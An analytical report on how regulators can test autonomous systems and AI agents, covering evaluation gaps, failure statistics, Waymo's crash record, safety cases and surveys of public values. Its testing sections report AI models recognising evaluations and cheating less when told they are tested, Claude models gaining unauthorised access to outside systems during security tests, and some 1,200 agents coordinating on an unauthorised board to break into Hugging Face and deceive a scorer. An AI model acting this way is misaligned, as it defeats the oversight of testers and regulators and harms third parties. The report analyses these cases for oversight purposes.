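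A gap in that direction is less dangerous, since a regulator relying on those tests would have been too cautious. But it offers little reassurance about other tests. Even if two products both behave better in use than in testing, a gap of unknown size can distort a comparison between them, because the one that does worse in the test may do better in use.

Some gaps arise from the test itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that rankings of agents and decisions about whether to deploy them vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' calibration improved, because the answer key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

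Test results can also mislead because of what the test leaves out. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents do especially well in software engineering because a program can check the result and errors surface quickly. They struggle most in fields such as law, where nobody can check the result immediately. A high score on coding tasks is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will perform when deciding benefits claims, where mistakes may emerge only months later on appeal.

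The problem is older than language models. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) describes how a certified system can fall back below an acceptable level of safety when someone moves it to a new setting or connects it to other equipment. Between 2005 and 2009 the United States recorded 56,000 incidents involving infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and medicines into a patient's bloodstream, and some patients were injured or died. The American regulator responded by asking for better software validation and an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that each device was safe.

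Unlike pumps of that generation, agents can change their behaviour during use. Reed and colleagues warn of "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. After six months of use, an agent may behave somewhat differently from the system the regulator tested, even if the developer has changed nothing. Test results should therefore expire, or at least be compared later with records from actual use.

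### Models that suspect a test

Test results are even harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

The figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. But an assessor has almost no basis for comparison, because only 4% of the cases show how the model acts when it voices no suspicion. The tests might still be representative if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary work. The regulator therefore also needs the rate of suspicion in real use, which is harder to collect because it means examining records of customers' work.

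Changing suppliers is unlikely to avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between test and use were those that most often misstated the test's purpose. This suggests that a model may fail a test because it has misinterpreted what the assessor wants.

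peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post based on a couple of days' work, found a stronger effect. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After the author added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task. It need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so gave away part of the purpose. If the effect is real, a regulator who announces a conduct test could see about a fifth of the cheating that would otherwise occur.

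Assessors mostly rely on a model's written reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes.

The reverse confusion caused trouble in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (end of August 2026) attributed the three incidents the company had disclosed by then, and the one at AISI, to a failure of operational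 security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

A regulator should not assume that calling something a simulation makes it safe, or that a model's behavior under that label predicts its behavior elsewhere. The developer may not know everything that happened, either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring, but few regulators could carry out a search of that size.

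Testing is also hazardous. After an incident of its own, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work. A government that requires tests before approval should expect to pay for such precautions and to face delays when they fail.

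### Agents in groups

Testing an agent alone does not show how it will behave among other agents, even if it passes every test. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board to communicate, and some of them spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings, including the agents' attempts to cheat on the test they were taking and deceive its scoring system.

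OpenAI had kept the agents in separate test environments, so an assessor who relied on that separation would have treated them as 1,200 independent trials. But the agents could share discoveries, so a method found by one became available to the rest. The incident also fits poorly with the expectation in *The Hot Mess of AI* that advanced systems will mostly fail in inconsistent ways. One incident does not refute a finding about averages, but sustained effort over several days looks more like pursuit of an unwanted goal than random error.

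To measure such effects, an assessor can run the same tasks with one agent alone and then with many, and compare how often each agent breaks a rule. Correlated failure needs a different comparison, because systems can fail together without interacting. Suppose two fraud filters each miss 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same fraud about 1% of the time, so a bank that uses the second to check the first cuts its losses sharply. If they miss exactly the same frauds, both fail 10% of the time and the second filter adds nothing. Dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if errors were independent gives 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow more capable, so a regulator should ask for this ratio before counting a second model as a safeguard.

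Whether anyone can run these tests depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A benefits agency that runs every agent in its claims process can test the whole process. When several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, none of them can test the whole system alone, so they need a shared arrangement. On the open internet, an agent will meet others that its owner has never heard of, and some failures will be beyond any single organisation's controls. Reid and colleagues say that researchers and standards bodies still need to work out how to evaluate groups of agents. Until they do, a good result for a single agent is mainly evidence about uses where it works alone.

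### What outside reviewers can establish

Developers run many of these tests themselves, so a regulator also needs to know how well their conclusions stand up to outside review. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented the harm. An approval based on a model's limited capabilities loses that basis when a more capable model replaces it.

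The reviewers also thought that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. This matters because passing a test is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models often pass too. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and 95% of safe models pass a certain test. If 80% of dangerous models would also pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 8.6%. If just 5% of dangerous models would pass, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. Developers should therefore show that their tests catch models with known faults, as well as reporting that the latest model passed.

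Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited what they could check, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that the company had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

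METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), used extensive non-public data to assess a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator can reach that kind of judgement for itself only if it has a legal right to see a company's internal evidence, including test results the company would prefer not to publish.

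## Setting and testing a reliability standard

A regulator who has measured how a system fails must still decide how often it may fail. That means choosing something to compare the system with, then working out how much evidence would show that it meets the standard.

### Choosing a comparator

The average human is the easiest benchmark to measure, because police, insurers and employers already record how often people fail. It is also a low benchmark, since the average for drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A machine could beat that average and still drive worse than most sober adults. A careful and competent human is closer to what we expect of a professional, but hardly anyone keeps separate statistics on such people.

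A regulator could instead require new systems to match the best one available, so the standard would rise as technology improves. Suppose human taxi drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, the leading driverless company has one and a newcomer has two. The newcomer would fail this standard despite having half as many injury crashes as human drivers. Keeping it off the road makes sense if the leader can carry all the passengers. If it can't, excluding the newcomer will leave some passengers riding with human drivers and protect the leader from competition.

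A fixed harm rate needs no comparison, so it suits jobs that no person could do, such as screening every card payment in the instant before it clears. Aircraft engineers use this kind of target, aiming for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But choosing the rate requires a value judgement.

Reed and colleagues propose holding machines to a human standard, which lets professionals judge a machine's work as they would a colleague's, and society already tolerates human levels of error. Where people can measure human and machine performance objectively, as in reading medical scans, regulators could set numerical minimums and raise them as systems improve.

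Reed and colleagues allow an exception for scarce services. Society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if it greatly shortened the wait for a diagnosis. The same could apply to prescriptions. Suppose doctors renewing 1,000 prescriptions would make 10 harmful mistakes, and another eight patients would come to harm because they ran out of medicine while waiting. A machine with no queue that made 14 harmful mistakes would be worse at prescribing than the doctors, but it would harm 14 people instead of 18. The argument holds only while doctors are scarce, and a health service that saves money by using the machine has less reason to hire more of them. A regulator who grants the exception should therefore give it an end date.

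A single average can also hide who is being harmed. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that overall comparisons with human drivers may mask important differences, because people drive differently depending on their experience, their condition and the road. A benefits system could match officials' overall error rate while making far more mistakes on claims from disabled people.

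### Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

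The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, said that the consultation would close on 9 September and that a final version would go to Parliament in 2027. The details could change before then.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The draft requires the vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, the lowest standard the Act allows. Ministers argue that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would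 delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. A higher standard would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation that uses much the same test as the draft. Some respondents thought the draft standard was unambitious because machines never get tired or drunk.

The draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and operate only within the limits of its design. It should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Comparisons with humans should use drivers representative of Britain who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The draft contains no numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically reliable crash rates, local police records are patchy, and most of the crashes would happen after the minister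 had authorised the vehicle.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle has driven many miles, which is an advantage over waiting for crashes. But the government is assuming that vehicles that behave well in tests will also injure fewer people. A car could drive well in every test and still misread a rare scene that no examiner thought to include. The Act requires the minister to report each year on how authorised vehicles perform, and those reports will be the main check on the assumption.

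### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a benefits system makes a harmful mistake in fewer than one decision in 100,000. If the true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting through n decisions without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The regulator looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

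n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' "rule of three", if a system makes n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 decisions without a failure.

If one harm occurs during the test, the regulator has to ask which failure rate would produce no more than one harm 5% of the time. Writing λ for the expected number of harms, n × p, the condition is

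e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is λ ≈ 4.74, so the test now needs about 474,000 decisions. With two harms it needs about 630,000.

The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, and worse systems would pass less often. It is not the chance that a system which passed is safe.

Retries weaken the test. A developer whose system is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Developers should therefore have to register each test before they start it and report all the results.

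The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 300,000 decisions is three times better than the standard, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 decisions without a failure. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs either a system far better than the standard or a longer test that allows a few failures.

A large bank can quickly gather 300,000 card payments for a test, and customers will report many of the wrongful blocks. A benefits agency might take months to make that many decisions and longer to learn which were wrong. No army could stage 300,000 realistic attacks to test a targeting system, and an adversary would change tactics before the testing was finished.

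### Driving to proof

Road deaths are so rare per mile that testing for them takes very long distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

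Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Showing that their death rate was 20% lower than human drivers' would take around 11 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because Americans report about 77 for every 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

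Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before sale by test driving alone. Their calculation still holds, but driverless taxis now cover hundreds of millions of miles with paying passengers. Regulators elsewhere can use that record before they authorise driverless cars.

### The record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

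| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using reports that American law requires. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

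The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicted 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, against a predicted 93, and 9 with cyclists, against a predicted 65. The smallest proportional reduction was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169. A car that never speeds or runs a red light can avoid most crashes at intersections, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

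Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tested the claim differently. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Driverless-vehicle companies have had to report tiny scrapes that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents involving several companies between 2021 and 2024, only 22% might have prompted such a call.

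Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

The choice of human benchmark can make a large difference to the result for a single city. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo adds unreported crashes and weights its figure towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the wider urban area and didn't add unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by its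 own method and about 76% by Teoh and colleagues' method. But across all the cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction, at 82% and 81%.

The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same kinds of street. IIHS president David Harkey called them safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Both analyses depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. No other operator publishes enough mileage for a comparison, and no national rule requires it, so we can infer little about Waymo's competitors from this result.

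Critics dispute how much Waymo's record proves. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved Waymo cars with nobody inside, so there were no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, although empty trips still add traffic.

Other criticisms, raised in the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), include the risk to other road users when a driverless car stops or brakes for no reason, and the unclear role of remote human operators. Waymo counts any crash in which another vehicle hits its stopped car, but it leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its vehicle because police data on human drivers leave them out too. The comparison with human drivers would therefore exclude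 a crash in which a cyclist swerves around a stalled taxi and hits a van.

Some harms involve no crash. Yarin and Anand (2026) point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that keeping a car from crashing is different from keeping its riders safe. Both work for businesses concerned with the safety of vulnerable people, so they have an interest in making this point, but a regulator who counts only collisions would indeed overlook a passenger left somewhere dangerous.

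Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison between its rate of deaths and that of human drivers. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation assumes that nobody died, and Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately.

The record also compares Waymo with the average driver, whereas Britain will use a careful and competent driver as its benchmark. Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average one to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Some drivers may be that good, but requiring it would be a demanding reading of "competent". Waymo therefore probably meets the British standard on the streets where it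 has been measured, though the result may not hold on British streets.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Autonomous systems often violate all of these assumptions.

Each software update changes the system, but Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles a month and issues an update every month. Even if the latest release had no serious-injury crashes in its month, that would only show that its rate was below 0.3 per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21, so the company would need 14 million miles without such a crash to show that a release beat human drivers, and it would replace the release before then. Most updates are small, so earlier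 miles surely count for something. Engineers have to judge how much they count from what changed, because this can't be worked out from the crash statistics.

Changed conditions cause the same difficulty. None of Waymo's cities in this dataset gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. Even in ordinary conditions, serious-injury rates for human drivers in Waymo's data range from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. A regulator in Glasgow should treat the American record as a reason to allow a trial, but would still need local evidence before setting a crash rate.

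AI agents raise a further problem because they often work in long chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable, but if every step must succeed and errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.98% of steps right. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and if this one repaired half of them, it would finish about 78% of tasks. But one early error can also spoil everything that follows, as when an agent misreads a claimant's income and calculates every payment from it. A regulator should therefore measure success on whole tasks, because even an accurate figure from a supplier for single steps could mislead.

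Correlation between failures doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes the worst days worse. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each act once a day, and each fails once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails on a typical day, and more than five fail on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 10,000 copies fail together about once in 27 years on average, and none fail on other days.

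Failures can have the same long-run rate whether they are spread out or happen all at once. A bank can apologise to one wrongly blocked customer a day, but 10,000 at once would overwhelm its phone lines. If driverless taxis running the same software all stopped together, they could block ambulances across a city. Shared infrastructure can cause such failures even when firms use different software, and Reed and colleagues warn that critical services increasingly depend on a few cloud and model providers.

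A year-long trial is unlikely to reveal the danger. If the copies' failures are perfectly correlated, their 3.65 million decisions amount to only 365 independent trials, one for each day, and the chance of seeing no failure is 96%. After a year without failures, someone who treated the decisions as independent would report an upper limit on the failure rate of less than one in a million decisions, when the true rate is one in 10,000.

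Partial correlation also does a lot of damage. A standard formula for the effective number of independent trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of copies acting together, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, a day's 10,000 decisions provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Regulators should therefore ask how many different days, places and kinds of input a test covered, as well as how many decisions it included.

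### When failures are too rare to test for

Some standards are out of reach even when every assumption holds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record can tell us about the future. Suppose we start with no knowledge of the failure rate and then watch a system run for a time t without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

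t ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system with a perfect record has only an even chance of repeating it over an equally long period. The same formula works for counts of decisions. If a benefits agency's system has made 300,000 decisions without a harmful mistake, the chance that it will make the next 300,000 without one is 50%. If the agency then used the system for 3 million decisions a year, the chance of a year without a harmful mistake would be about 9%.

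For benefits decisions, a few mistakes a year may be tolerable. The aviation target cannot be tested this way, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as experience with similar products, good development practice and backup systems, could fill the gap. They found it could add some confidence, but not nearly enough to support claims of such extreme reliability. Even separately written backup programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

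Regulators approve aircraft software after examining how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. They rely on their judgement that this process leaves few dangerous faults, rather than on a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours. This approach has worked well for software whose designers wrote its rules, and aircraft that use it fly safely every day. The same judgement is harder to make about a system that learned its behaviour from data.

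### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case sets out this kind of judgement so that others can examine it. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company starts with a broad claim, such as that its taxi poses no unreasonable risk in central Leeds, and divides it into narrower ones, for example that the car will detect a child stepping out between parked vans and that it will stop safely if a sensor fails. Each claim needs evidence from simulations, track tests, road miles or engineering analysis.

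The planned UN regulation would require manufacturers to make a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and to run a safety management system that monitors vehicles in service. Their testing methods would also be reviewed. Waymo already uses a safety case. It checks each release against the company's own acceptance criteria before launch, and later uses crash statistics to test whether that process worked.

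This approach deals with several of the problems above. A developer can simulate a child running into the road thousands of times without waiting for it to happen. After an update, engineers can identify which claims the change affects and test those again. They can also examine shared causes of failure, such as a map error that would reach every car at once. A safety case can also address why a system acted as it did. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speeding car, which may have had the wrong speed limit or may have sped up to avoid an accident. The two call for different corrections.

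Safety cases are flexible, which makes them useful but also easy to write badly. The company seeking approval usually writes the case, and it has much more reason to look for evidence that the system is safe than for evidence that it isn't. A safety case can also address every hazard it lists but omit a fatal one. Even a small update to a learned system may change behaviour that engineers expected to stay the same, so they may retest the wrong claims.

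In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though a safety case for the aircraft had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers that brought the aircraft down and had left many known hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to test that assumption.

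Reviewers may not be able to correct such faults. Reed and colleagues note that expertise in autonomous AI is scarce, and that oversight without it can become a formality. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty, so reviewers have little to check a case against. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" also doesn't state what the risk is being compared with. The company in effect sets its own standard unless its case gives a number or specifies the kind of human used for comparison.

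Regulators can guard against some of this by paying for an independent team to attack the argument, and by requiring the developer to make predictions that later experience could disprove. Suppose a taxi company's case includes a prediction of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. The regulator should then expect about seven over the next 10 million miles. If there are 14 or more, the regulator should reopen the case, regardless of the average for human drivers, because a count that high would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the company's prediction were correct.

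## Finding out whether people agree on the values at stake

More testing cannot settle a dispute about values, so a regulator also has to find out how far people agree on what counts as harm and how much harm is tolerable.

### The cohesion argument

According to one argument in legal scholarship, whether to delegate a decision to a system depends on how far people agree on the values at stake, as well as on how predictable and reliable the system is. A system that decides benefits claims, for example, affects people's interests, here claimants' incomes, and also the values behind them, such as the beliefs that the state should treat similar people alike and leave nobody destitute.

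When a delegated decision has consequences that nobody could fully predict, shared values make them easier to judge and so, on this view, easier to accept. Suppose an agent that renews prescriptions starts unexpectedly sending reminders to patients' relatives. If everyone in the community puts medical privacy first, they will call this a breach and the pharmacy will stop it. If many of them think families should help look after the sick, they will argue about whether anything went wrong. The conclusion is that a more cohesive society can accept more risk when it delegates.

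The argument is weakest where it moves from judging a risk to accepting it, because people can judge a risk alike and all reject it. If everyone in a society opposes letting machines choose whom to kill, they agree completely on the values at stake and will accept no risk from such a machine. A defender could reply that the argument is about how much risk a society could accept without becoming divided, and that a cohesive society may still decline to accept that much. This version is more plausible but harder to test, since a cohesive country that refuses to delegate no longer counts as evidence against it.

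### Risk, values and trust

The argument also conflates accepting a risk, agreeing on values and trusting institutions. Social scientists often count trust as part of cohesion, so the three are easy to confuse, but a person can do one without the others. A passenger may accept the risk of a driverless taxi because it is cheap, whatever she thinks of the company or its regulator. Two neighbours may agree that a wrongful refusal of benefits is worse than a wrongful payment, though only one of them trusts the agency to correct its mistakes. Someone else may trust the agency and still not want a machine to decide.

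A regulator should therefore ask people separately whether they would let the system decide their claim, which of its two possible mistakes is worse, and whether they expect the agency to correct a mistake. A better appeals process might make people more confident that mistakes will be corrected, but it would do little for people who disagree about which mistake is worse.

People may trust an AI system, the company that made it and the agency that uses it to different degrees. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted AI companies even less than the technology. Braun's *Socio-Political Challenges of Delegating Human Decision-Making to Machines* (2019) argues that debates about responsible AI concentrate on improving the system and neglect when, why and how people should delegate to it. Braun compares delegation to hiring an agent. However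 much the agent knows, the client's main worry is whether the agent will represent the client's interests. On this view, a benefits system with an excellent test record could still be untrustworthy if the agency had bought it mainly to cut spending.

### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest study of public values about autonomous systems used an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) showed visitors to a website a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked what it should do. For example, after a brake failure the car might stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

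Visitors judged dilemmas in sets of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two dilemmas for each of six characteristics: the victims' sex, age, fitness, social status, number, and whether they were humans or pets. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers combined millions of answers to estimate how much each of the nine factors mattered on its own.

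The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but even these were far from unanimous. The chance of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing older ones. Since the car spares one group or the other, roughly one choice in four favoured the old.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the experiment's published scores for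 four countries, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest:

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people over older | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's zero is relative. It doesn't mean that Japanese respondents were indifferent to how many people died.

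Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, and people in countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters less equally. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected. The scenarios assumed certainty about who everyone was and who would die, which real cars do not have.

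Another objection is philosophical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that adding up facts cannot show what is right. Some preferences may be prejudices, which would be built into any car designed around them. Respondents, for instance, showed a weak preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments should obey the results, but regulators can use them to see which rules they will need to defend. For example, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the widespread preference for saving children. A government may agree with the commission, but it then has to explain its rule and expect a backlash when a car kills a child to spare an adult.

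### How much safer people want the machine to be

The Moral Machine measured whom people would spare in an unavoidable crash. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked how safe a car must be before people accept it at all. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, 1,745 of whom answered all the key questions. Half the sample gave the minimum safety they would require from a self-driving taxi, and the other half gave the minimum for a human driver working for a ride company.

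Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was that they rated their own driving highly. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving higher demanded a safer car. The scale did not let anyone rate themselves worse than average, but a second study avoided this by using percentile ranks and found a similar link. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct people's inflated view of their own driving and found it very hard to change.

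Respondents also set high standards for the human driver. In the first study, their extra reluctance to ride with a machine was statistically significant only at the 75% and 90% safety levels. Much of their demand for near-perfect safety therefore applied to human drivers as well as machines.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used a less direct method in China and South Korea. They showed people a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether they would accept each one. Some participants judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving cars. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of participants who accepted each level of risk. They then compared the levels that the same share would accept for the two kinds. The Chinese answers came from an earlier survey of 499 people, which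 Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) had used to introduce the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*.

On average, people in South Korea and China implicitly required self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones when the risk was death. When the risk was injury, they required the cars to be 4.0 times as safe in South Korea and 2.4 times as safe in China. Waymo's reported record on injury crashes, about 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark, would meet both countries' requirements for injuries. Its record on deaths, where people required the most safety, is still too short to compare.

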